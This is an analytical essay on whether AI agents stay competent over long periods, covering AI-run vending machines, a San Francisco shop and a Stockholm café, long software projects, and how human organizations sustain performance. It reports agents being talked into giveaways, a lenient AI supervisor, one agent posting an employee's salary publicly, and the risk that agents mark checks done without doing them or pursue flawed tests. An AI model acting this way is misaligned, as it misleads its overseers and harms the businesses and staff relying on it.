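Other machines had similar problems. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven in the offices of several companies, running on six models, with total sales of just over $14,000. Its *Safety Report* (2025) says that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. The agents used their tools effectively and did small tasks well, but were weak at long-term planning and general judgment. One agent held a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. When a customer questioned the finances, the agent asked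 Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped counteract requests for such deals.

Agents' language became steadily more grandiose as they read their own and each other's messages, and in extreme cases they stopped using their tools efficiently. One agent, waiting half an hour for staff to handle refunds, called the delay a nuclear payment apocalypse and filled its records with pointless notes and tasks. This drift resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured in their running-total tests.

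### Procedures, tools and a supervising agent

The shop began to make money in its second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by the end of the phase, and that the business had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewritten its instructions and given it better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item in stock, track its dealings with customers, check prices in a web browser, set itself reminders and collect payment before ordering.

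Adding procedures was among the most effective changes. In the first phase, the agent answered requests for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The new instructions made it check both with its research tools before giving a quote. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic. Anthropic compares this to the way checklists help employees avoid common mistakes.

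The supervising agent was much less useful. Anthropic appointed an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set sales targets and approve or reject financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the entire sale. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

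Dividing the work helped more. A third agent took over custom T-shirts, hats and similar goods, and many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic attributes part of that success to the clear separation of roles, which left the first agent free to sell food and drinks.

The results do not show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept changing the model, the instructions and the tools during the same months. Customers were also beginning to tire of pressing the agent for deals, which may explain part of the improvement.

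The agents also still needed people to step in. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both the shopkeeper and its supervisor were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also mistook a vote on the supervisor's name for a vote on who should hold the job, and announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive.

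In November 2025, Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* journalists test both the old and the new arrangement on a vending machine in their newsroom. NextDraft's *Bottom of the News* quotes the newspaper's account that the agent gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that reporters had talked it into buying for marketing. It also ordered a live fish. *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* (Toohey, 2025) reports that the agent had lost more than $1,000 after three weeks. The journalists were trying to trick the agent, so the trial is weak evidence of how it would treat ordinary customers. But it suggests that the profits in Anthropic's offices depended partly on who was buying.

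By June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson considered vending machines a solved problem. He told Fortune (2026) that AI was "zero years away" from replacing people in a vending-machine operation, two years away at a company like Walmart and five in health care. He said the agent is very good at a single task but "gets a bit overwhelmed" when people ask it for a hundred things at once.

### A gift shop and a café

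In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles, games and art prints. An agent named Luna runs the shop and initially used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave the agent $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. The agent chose the stock, designed the logo and hired staff through job sites. It then failed to schedule anyone for opening day, and one of its new employees came in at the last minute (SFist, 2026).

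The shop has lost money since it opened. Soon after the opening, Luna estimated that the shop cost about $14,300 a month to run and took in $6,000 to $8,000, according to Observer. After five months, total revenue was only about $20,000, or $4,000 a month, and the AI model alone had cost about as much, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The same article says that just over $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing an August *New York Times* report, instead says that the shop was down $62,000. The two accounts may count different costs, or one may have confused the money left with the money lost.

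Luna has been weakest at managing people. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. It answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". It offered an employee an advance on her pay through a payment service on which it had no account, and it posted another employee's salary in a public channel. Getting these decisions right doesn't take much skill. A manager who made one such mistake would probably get a second chance, but Luna kept making the same kind of mistake for months.

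According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Andon Labs asked its AI agent Luna to review the record of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna suggested a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. Headlines in August, including Barmann's (2026) *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, described this as Luna firing an employee.

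The café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 with an agent named Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and had a budget of $21,000. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for baristas, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, but it was much worse at daily ordering. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) relays an Associated Press report that it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some days it bought too much bread, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, because the agent forgot old orders once they dropped out of it. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested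 an oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports that the café spent about $38,000 under Gemini, against revenue of $9,000. Andon Labs then moved the agent to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cut back the ordering. It seems to have cut too far. By November the agent was running on a newer OpenAI model, and Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026) describes an empty display case. During the summer the agent had noticed that some pastries went unsold, and it had stopped ordering fresh food altogether, leaving only a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps for a long time. A barista said that groups came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left. On most days the café made fewer than ten sales, and on many of them the cost of running the AI equalled or exceeded the day's revenue, as Tuutti (2026),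 in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports.

These losses do not show that a person would have done better. Many new cafés and gift shops lose money in their first year, and Andon Labs ran no shop with a human manager for comparison. Its founders did not expect the San Francisco shop to be lucrative, and the store lead said in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) that the staff weren't pushing sales. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, acknowledges that curiosity about the AI also brings in customers, so the sales figures may make the agents look better than they are. The pattern of mistakes is better evidence of how well the agents ran the shops than the losses are. At the same café, one model ordered far too much, and its successors then ordered almost nothing for months while customers walked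 out.

### How much people did

People did much of the work in all these businesses, including some of the management. In Anthropic's offices, they restocked the shelves, approved purchases and got the agents out of bad deals. In San Francisco, Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits and, as etailment reports, stepped in several times because the agent did not reliably follow labour law. The company also employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent. In Stockholm, the baristas bought pastries at a supermarket when the agent missed the bakery's deadline.

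The employees disagree about how much they supervise the agent and how much it supervises them. One worker told Pirate Wires that the agent supervising him was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told the *New York Times* that she has to "boss the boss more than in a normal situation." She said the agent forgets things and that an AI boss would not work without humans around it. Both accounts fit an agent that does the paperwork while the staff keep the shop running.

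A profit figure doesn't show this help. Two agents with the same balance would differ greatly in sustained competence if one needed rescuing every day and the other once a month. Counting the interventions and recording how much each one saved would measure that difference directly.

### Long software projects

A software project can go on for much longer than any single agent can remember. In November 2025, Anthropic's engineers published a scaffold for such projects. Without it, they had seen agents fail in two typical ways. An agent would try to build a whole application at once and run out of context halfway, leaving undocumented, half-finished code. Later in a project, a new session would see what had already been built and declare the job done.

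Their scaffold splits the project into sessions, each with an empty context window. The first session sets up the project. It writes a script that starts the application, a progress file and a list of features, which ran to more than 200 for a copy of a chat website. Every feature begins with the label "failing". Each later session then follows the same routine:

1. It reads the progress file and the record of recent changes.
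2. It starts the application and checks that the basic functions still work.
3. It picks one unfinished feature and builds only that.
4. It tests the feature in a web browser, as a user would, before marking it as passing.
5. It saves the code and writes a summary for the next session.

The saved versions let a session return to the last working state if it breaks something. The list of failing features prevents a session from finishing early by showing how much work remains. Starting with a fresh context also means the agent doesn't have to process hundreds of pages of its own old mistakes and chatter. The agent still has to write good notes, because a false entry in the progress file would mislead every later session.

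In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described using a similar arrangement to have 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working at once, write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. They needed nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, and the computing cost just under $20,000, about what Luna's AI cost in five months. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

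Each agent ran in a simple loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the software that merged their changes rejected the second claim, and the second agent chose another task. No agent supervised the others. Tests determined whether the work was right, and Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the environment. He warned that an agent will solve whatever problem the tests pose, so a flawed test leads it to pursue the wrong goal.

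Parallel work stopped working on the Linux kernel because it was one huge job. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault was in the few files that the new compiler had handled, so each agent could look for a different bug.

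The compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produced ran slower than GCC's unoptimized code. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, which suggests that it had nearly reached the largest size these agents could manage.

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, went faster still. A port rewrites an existing program in another language or for another system. This one covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising the agents. Porting suits agents well because the old program already defines the right behaviour, so anyone can check the new version against it piece by piece.

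Anthropic sells the model behind the compiler and bought Bun in December 2025, and companies are more likely to publicize projects that worked. The two cases therefore show what agents can do with a good setup, but not how often such projects succeed.

### Why a shop is harder to check

Much of the difference between the shops and the software comes from how soon an error is noticed. Suppose an agent goes off course in 1% of its steps. If a test reveals the error almost at once and the agent takes two steps on average to fix it, the agent is on course 98% of the time in the two-state model. If nobody notices for 100 steps on average, it is on course only half the time, even though it is just as skilled at each step.

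In software, tests usually reveal failures quickly and clearly, and developers can undo most errors by restoring a saved version. A café has some similar checks, such as a count of unsold pastries each evening, but no record of customers who would have bought a pastry and left without one. The agent responded to the count and cut waste to nearly zero, but it also drove customers away. The barista knew what was happening, but no test included what he knew.

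Other faults in the shops would be easier to fix with a scaffold. An order book that the software consults before each purchase would probably have stopped the repeat orders that Hanna Petersson blamed on the context window. A rule requiring somebody to be on shift at all times would have caught the closures. Anthropic's price check was a rule of this kind, and it worked. But an agent can't use such a rule to decide whether a book that normally sells for $25 should cost $48, as it did in Luna's shop. The agent would have to try several prices, wait for enough sales to compare them, and allow for the weather and the season.

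The software projects were also long bounded tasks. Someone decided at the start what the compiler had to do, and the agents could stop once it did that. Maintaining a compiler for years, as users ask for new features and processors change, would be an ongoing role. The trouble with new features breaking old ones suggests that agents might struggle with it.

### The model or the arrangement

Carlini's project gives some evidence of how much the result depended on the model rather than the scaffold. When he tried earlier models on the same problem, those before Claude Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 could build one that passed large test suites but could not compile large real programs. Good tests and fresh contexts are therefore not enough for a weak model to complete a long project. A scaffold can only help an agent that can do most of the individual steps.

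The arrangement around the model also seems to account for much of an agent's sustained competence. No session in the compiler project lasted anywhere near the full two weeks. Files, tests and a loop that started new sessions provided the continuity. Changing the model at the café changed the mistakes but did not produce a profit, while new procedures at Anthropic's shop made its quotes realistic. Neither comparison is clean, because Anthropic changed the model along with the procedures, and the café's customers and seasons changed along with its models. In the simulated shop of Shi and colleagues, which is better controlled, the same models did better on average with a richer scaffold.

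A fair test in a real business would run an old and a new model under both an old and a new setup, in similar shops at the same time. It would also have to count the work of the people involved. Carlini designed the tests that kept his agents on track, and one engineer supervised the port of Bun. The baristas in Stockholm did similar work without such tools, noticing what the agent had missed and going out to buy bread.

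## How organizations keep people competent over months and years

People also depend on the organization around them. A hospital can treat patients all night because nurses work in shifts, and a bank finds a missing payment because a second clerk reconciles the accounts. An employee therefore has institutional support that an agent working alone lacks. A fair comparison of the two needs to account for what the institution contributes and which of its practices would also work for agents.

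### What people cannot sustain alone

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they had been on watch, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small jumps, about one a second, and reported the occasional double jump. In his results, published in 1948, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies. Later experiments found the same pattern in many other tasks, and psychologists call it the vigilance decrement.

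Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that urging the watchers to be especially attentive had no effect, but a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their results reduced or removed the decline in their vigilance. The remedy was to organize the watch better, and the RAF shortened its operators' turns at the radar.

Psychologists still disagree about why watchers report fewer signals over time. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or may see it as well as before but want more evidence before reporting it. The National Academies chapter favours greater caution as the explanation for many tasks, perhaps because watchers learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate add that watchers may stop looking for a while. People who trained with frequent signals went on to detect more of them even after signals became rare, which is another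 reason to plant known errors in the agent's work that a reviewer checks. In several experiments with 6 to 36 sources to watch, the decline was small or absent over several hours, although the watchers still missed some signals.

Skills also fade without practice. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, 1998) pooled 53 studies and found that performance dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. A drop of that size puts the average person below roughly nine in ten of those tested right after training. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. Airlines regularly send pilots back to the simulator to counter this decay.

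A language model has an advantage over people here because it doesn't get bored or lose skills it isn't using. Its accuracy can still fall as its context window fills, and starting a fresh session is a little like replacing a tired worker with a rested one. Its skills can also change suddenly when its owner upgrades to a new model. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 ran a vending machine much worse than its predecessor did.

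### Grading a job by how long judgement goes unchecked

Elliott Jaques, a Canadian psychoanalyst and management theorist, also used the length of tasks to measure jobs. After the Second World War, he was studying pay disputes at Glacier, a British metalworking company. According to *Elliott Jaques Levels With You* in strategy+business, three shop stewards told him that pay periods grew longer with rank, from an hourly wage on the factory floor to an annual salary for executives. Jaques concluded that the level of a job depends on how long its holder must rely on her own judgement.

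Jaques divided every job into a prescribed part, which somebody can check against a rule, and a discretionary part, which requires judgement. A foreman who sends a junior to buy a wrench can specify its size and make, and can see at once whether the junior bought the right one. Slightly poor judgement takes longer to show. Jaques used the term "time-span of discretion" for the longest period it can continue before a superior would notice.

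Laner, Grossman and Baker (1969), in *Measurement of Responsibility*, describe how he measured it. The analyst interviews the manager and narrows down the standard the manager expects. In one example, the analyst wants to know how many invoices a clerk should check each day. One would be far too few and a thousand impossible, and the manager eventually settles on 30 to 35. A clerk who checks 28 or 29 a day is slightly too slow, and after two weeks she has checked about 285 when the manager expected at least 300. The manager might just notice, but he would need another week or two to be sure, so the time-span is about four weeks.

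For jobs with several tasks running at once, Jaques used the longest task. In his later method, he measured the time from when that task was assigned to its target completion date. On his scale, a salesclerk's time-span is under three months, a department head's is one to two years, and that of a very large company's chief executive may be several decades.

Laner and colleagues tried Jaques's time-span method for 18 months in factories around San Francisco Bay. Their main objection was that the result depends entirely on a job's longest task. Jaques had found tasks of two, three and five years in a plant manager's job, but all of them concerned planning and new equipment. Laner and colleagues never found a task longer than a year and a half in the daily running of plants, so an interviewer who missed the occasional projects would understate the time-span by 70%. Equally competent analysts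 also got different results for the same jobs, especially on the shop floor. Glacier's own workers refused to let the measure replace collective bargaining over pay. Laner and colleagues still considered it a valuable tool for managerial jobs, where it had no serious competitor.

Jaques's main evidence was that people whose jobs had similar time-spans named similar amounts when he asked them in confidence what pay would be fair. Some independent tests support his view. Gould measured 37 posts in academic libraries and found time-spans from two weeks to 18 months, with a high correlation between time-span and the pay people considered fair. Richardson's *Fair Pay and Work* reports a similar relationship from a controlled experiment at Honeywell. *Level of work and felt fair pay* (Carraher and Chait, 1999) found that the level of work predicted actual pay among 152 public employees. These results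 support time-span as a guide to pay, but they do not show that people with long time-spans do their jobs well.

The resemblance to an AI agent's time horizon is real but limited.

| | Time horizon | Time-span of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Describes | An agent's ability | A job |
| Unit | Hours a skilled person would work on the task | Calendar time until the task is due or poor judgement shows |
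| Tasks counted | Separate tasks, each with a test of success | The longest task in the job, done alongside all the others |
| Success rate | Stated, such as 50% or 80% | None |

A purchasing manager might take three months to conclude a contract but spend only 16 hours working on it. This is a 16-hour task on METR's scale and a three-month task on Jaques's. An agent with a 16-hour horizon might be able to do the work, but an employer can't tell from the horizon whether the agent would remember to chase the supplier in week seven while handling forty other matters.

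Saffo (2011), in *Time Span of Discretion*, treats time-span as a personal trait, the longest task a person can successfully undertake. This is much closer to a time horizon. Jaques believed people have an inborn limit of this kind, which rises as they mature, but that claim is more contentious than his measure of jobs and rests largely on his own studies of careers.

A long time-span isn't evidence of competence either. The agent running the Stockholm café stopped ordering fresh food in the summer and was still not ordering it in November. It had months of discretion because nobody corrected it sooner. An owner can still use time-span to see how long a slightly bad policy can run before she finds out.

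### Handovers and checklists

Shifts limit how long anyone has to stay alert, but patients then pass to staff who did not see what happened earlier. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* notes that handovers in US hospitals became more frequent after trainee doctors' working week was capped at 80 hours.

I-PASS is a standard procedure for these handovers. The outgoing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists what needs doing and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back, so that the outgoing doctor can correct misunderstandings before leaving. Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS, along with training, in nine programmes for trainee doctors in the United States and Canada, and published the results in 2014. Before the change, doctors made about 24 medical errors per 100 admissions,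 according to *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs*. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* reports that errors then fell by 23% and cases of preventable harm by 30%. The study had no control group, but unpreventable harm hardly changed, so healthier patients probably do not explain the improvement.

Later evidence is more mixed. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 written handovers. Eight of nine elements were better 18 months after the intervention, but the researchers found no significant difference in readmissions or complications such as urinary infections. Staff also tend to drift back to old habits. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the most evident limitation and cites a study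 in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96%.

Handovers are among the easiest practices to adapt for agents. When a scaffold compacts an agent's history, the summary is a handover from one session to the next, and usually nobody checks what the new session has understood. The scaffold could require the new session to restate the plan and the open tasks, and could check the answer against the full record. It could also keep the old session available for questions, whereas a doctor has to go home and sleep after a night shift. Software can enforce a complete handover every time, so agents should not fall out of the habit as hospital staff do.

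Skilled people also forget routine steps when they are busy, and checklists help prevent this. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the count of instruments. The team goes through some items aloud before anaesthesia, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared about 3,700 operations before the checklist was introduced with about 4,000 afterwards, at eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and serious complications from 11% to 7%.

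The gains nearly disappeared when Ontario introduced checklists across the province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) covers about 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The margin of error is consistent with a reduction in deaths of up to a fifth, but not with the halving found in 2009. Ontario's death rate was already lower than the rate the eight hospitals in the 2009 study achieved with the checklist, so there was less to gain. Hospitals also reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but staff may have completed the form without doing the checks. A Norwegian trial that introduced the checklist to surgical units in random order found a large drop in complications, from 19.9% to 11.5%. How a team adopts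 the checklist probably matters as much as the list itself.

A scaffold can enforce a checklist more strictly than a hospital can, for example by blocking an order until the agent has looked up the price. Anthropic's shop improved after it got rules like this. However, an agent might mark an item as done without doing it, as hospital staff may have done in Ontario. Items that software can verify are therefore more useful than items the agent reports on.

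### Second pairs of eyes

Many firms have one employee approve a payment, a second make it and a third record it. The other two can then catch an honest mistake, and a thief needs an accomplice. Barings Bank did not separate duties this way in Singapore, where Nick Leeson both traded and ran the office that recorded his trades. He hid his losses until they reached £827 million, and the bank collapsed in 1995. The case illustrates how long one person can conceal a failure when duties are not separated, though one disaster is not enough to estimate how much separating them normally saves.

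The evidence for audits is better. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. He told a randomly chosen group that government auditors would certainly examine their project, instead of the usual 4% chance. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. The share of money missing was about eight percentage points lower in the audited villages.

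An owner can separate duties by not letting the shopkeeping agent make payments. This helps less if the agent that approves payments runs on the same model, as Anthropic found with its overly lenient AI chief executive. Audits still uncover an agent's mistakes, but part of the effect Olken measured came from villagers expecting to be caught, and that expectation may not affect an agent the same way.

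Supervising new employees in stages limits the damage they can do while a manager learns whom to trust. They start with short tasks and frequent review, and get longer tasks once their results are good. In Jaques's terms, promotion lengthens the time-span. But success in one job can be a poor guide to success in the next. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) studied sales staff at 131 firms and found that the firms tended to promote their best sellers, but that among those promoted, the better sellers made worse managers on average.

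Staged trust works well for agents. An owner can raise an agent's spending limit from $50 to $500 after some months of sound purchases. But good purchasing is weak evidence that an agent can manage staff, which was the weakest area for Luna, the agent that ran the San Francisco shop. The purchasing record also applies only to the model and scaffold that produced it, so the owner should return to a lower limit when she changes either.

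### What an organization remembers

A firm can keep doing something competently after everyone who devised it has left. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, argued that routines serve as a firm's memory, which it maintains largely by carrying them out. Files hold only part of this knowledge, so a new clerk learns to handle a late invoice from colleagues and from complaints about his mistakes as well as from the form.

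Such memory fades when it isn't used. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied American shipyards that built cargo ships in the Second World War. A yard's recent output predicted its productivity much better than older output did. They estimated that only about 3% of a yard's accumulated know-how would have lasted a year without production. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better data on the yards and found much slower forgetting, so the size of the loss remains uncertain.

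An agent has no coworkers nearby to ask, and it keeps what it learned last month only if it or its scaffold wrote it down. Written routines have one advantage for agents, which is that an owner can give a corrected procedure to a hundred copies at once, whereas a hundred employees would need training. Knowledge that nobody has recorded is the harder problem. The Stockholm barista knew that lunchtime customers were leaving hungry, and he would probably have mentioned it to a human manager working in the café.

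### Aircraft carriers and other dangerous places

In the 1980s, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley began to study organizations that do hazardous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. They called these high-reliability organizations. A carrier's crew is young and turns over within a few years, yet it lands aircraft on a short, moving deck day and night. Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, attribute this to crew members fitting their actions to everyone else's. Responsibilities overlap, so several people watch each landing, and even a junior sailor can stop one.

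Crews also treat small errors as valuable information. In an often-retold incident, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck. The commanders diverted all airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found it, and the next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony.

The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for handovers or audits. The researchers chose organizations with good records and watched how they worked, without comparing them with similar organizations that had failed. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan (1993) examined the US nuclear weapons system, which also had an excellent record, and found a series of dangerous near misses. He argued that organizations have reasons to hide near misses, so a good record may partly reflect luck and unreported events.

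Builders of agents can copy some of the carrier's structure by assigning several agents to watch the same operation and letting any of them halt it. The sailor's behavior is harder to copy. He noticed a danger that no instruction covered and reported his own mistake without being asked. Agents in real shops have mostly waited for people to point out what had gone wrong.

### What rests on human traits

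Besides following procedures, employees stay competent by learning from experience, even if nobody writes down what they learn. Most agents in the simulated online shops of *E-Commerce Bench* did not learn to get better prices from suppliers they already knew, and Luna repeated the same kind of staffing mistake for months. Notes can replace some of this learning if the agent records the right lesson and then follows it.

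People also care about their reputation because it affects their future income. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, had an established seller offer matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more when they saw the established name. An agent gains nothing personally from a good reputation, though its developer does, since customers can move to a competitor. But that pressure improves the next model rather than the one already in use.

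Fear of dismissal also has a measurable effect. Jacob (2013), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Teacher Effort*, studied Chicago's public schools after a new agreement let principals dismiss teachers in their probationary years without the usual hearings. Annual absences among those teachers fell by about 10%. An owner can replace an AI agent far more easily than a principal can dismiss a teacher, which protects the owner once she recognizes that an agent is bad. But there is little reason to expect the prospect of replacement to make the agent more careful.

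Differences between colleagues may be the hardest trait of organizations to reproduce with AI agents. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 10% do. Human colleagues fall in between, because they differ in training, experience and temperament. Two copies of one model are likely to be much closer to 10%.

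Having a model from a different developer check an agent's work helps less than one might hope, because the two models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A stock count or a barista is likely to fail for different reasons, so either can catch errors that a second model would repeat.

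## Forecasts of AI as a drop-in remote worker, and how they fared

A drop-in remote worker is an AI agent that an employer could hire like a person who works from home. The employer would give it an email address, access to the company's software and an introduction to the work, and it would do the job for weeks or months with ordinary supervision. The employer would not redesign the job around it, so it would need the sustained competence of a human employee.

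### What the forecasters predicted

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought it very plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, and he expected something much like a drop-in remote worker by then. It would join a company, message its colleagues, use their software and work independently for weeks to finish a large project. He saw three main obstacles: models lacked the background knowledge that a new employee picks up, could not work on one problem for long, and could not use a computer as a person does. He expected developers to remove all three, so in his view sustained competence would follow from peak ability with some extra engineering.

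Aschenbrenner also predicted that the drop-in worker could affect the economy suddenly, because it would need little integration. Weaker models take a lot of work to build into a business, and many firms might not finish that work before the drop-in worker appeared.

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change companies' output.

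The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of its co-authors on Astral Codex Ten, described agents that would improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027, coding agents would become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, and AI would pass the human level around the middle of the year. Superintelligence would follow by early 2028. The subtitle noted that the date might be 2028 instead.

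The sceptics mostly doubted that agents would learn on the job. Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, study their own failures and make small improvements as they practise, while a language model starts each session where it started the last one. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next student. He gave about even odds that an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager by 2028, and about even odds that one could learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

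Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, told Patel in October 2025 that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. He said he would not give an agent the work he would give an employee or an intern, because agents could not yet remember what people told them, use a computer well or keep learning. At Tesla, he said, each additional "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, had taken about as much work as the one before.

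### What agents could do in 2025

Two tests from the autumn of 2025 give very different impressions of how close agents were to being drop-in remote workers. For GDPval, OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, to write tasks based on their own work. A typical task took about seven hours and produced, for example, a report or a spreadsheet. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. When OpenAI published the test in September, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2.

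The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. Half of the projects had taken more than about 11 hours. Each agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

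The choice of work explains part of the gap between the tests. Most GDPval tasks end in documents, which language models produce well, but many of the freelance projects involved video, 3D models or architectural drawings. The freelance test also measured whether a client would accept the work, while GDPval measured which of two products an expert preferred. Both tests consist of bounded tasks, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent could hold a job. Models have improved a great deal since, so these results are better evidence about Altman's forecast for 2025 than about agents now.

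Anthropic's engineers were among the heaviest users of AI agents in 2025. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, describes a survey of 132 of them in August of that year. They reported getting more done and working outside their usual expertise, but they could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones, so the agents did not take over any engineer's whole job.

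The sceptics also had to revise their views quickly. Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that in December 2025, two months after his interview with Patel, Karpathy tried new coding agents and wrote that the profession was being "dramatically refactored". That is a large change in programmers' work, but it doesn't contradict his view that an agent one could treat as an employee might be a decade away.

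### OpenAI's automated research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its year-old goal of building an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set priorities, assess results and decide what to deploy, and agents rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

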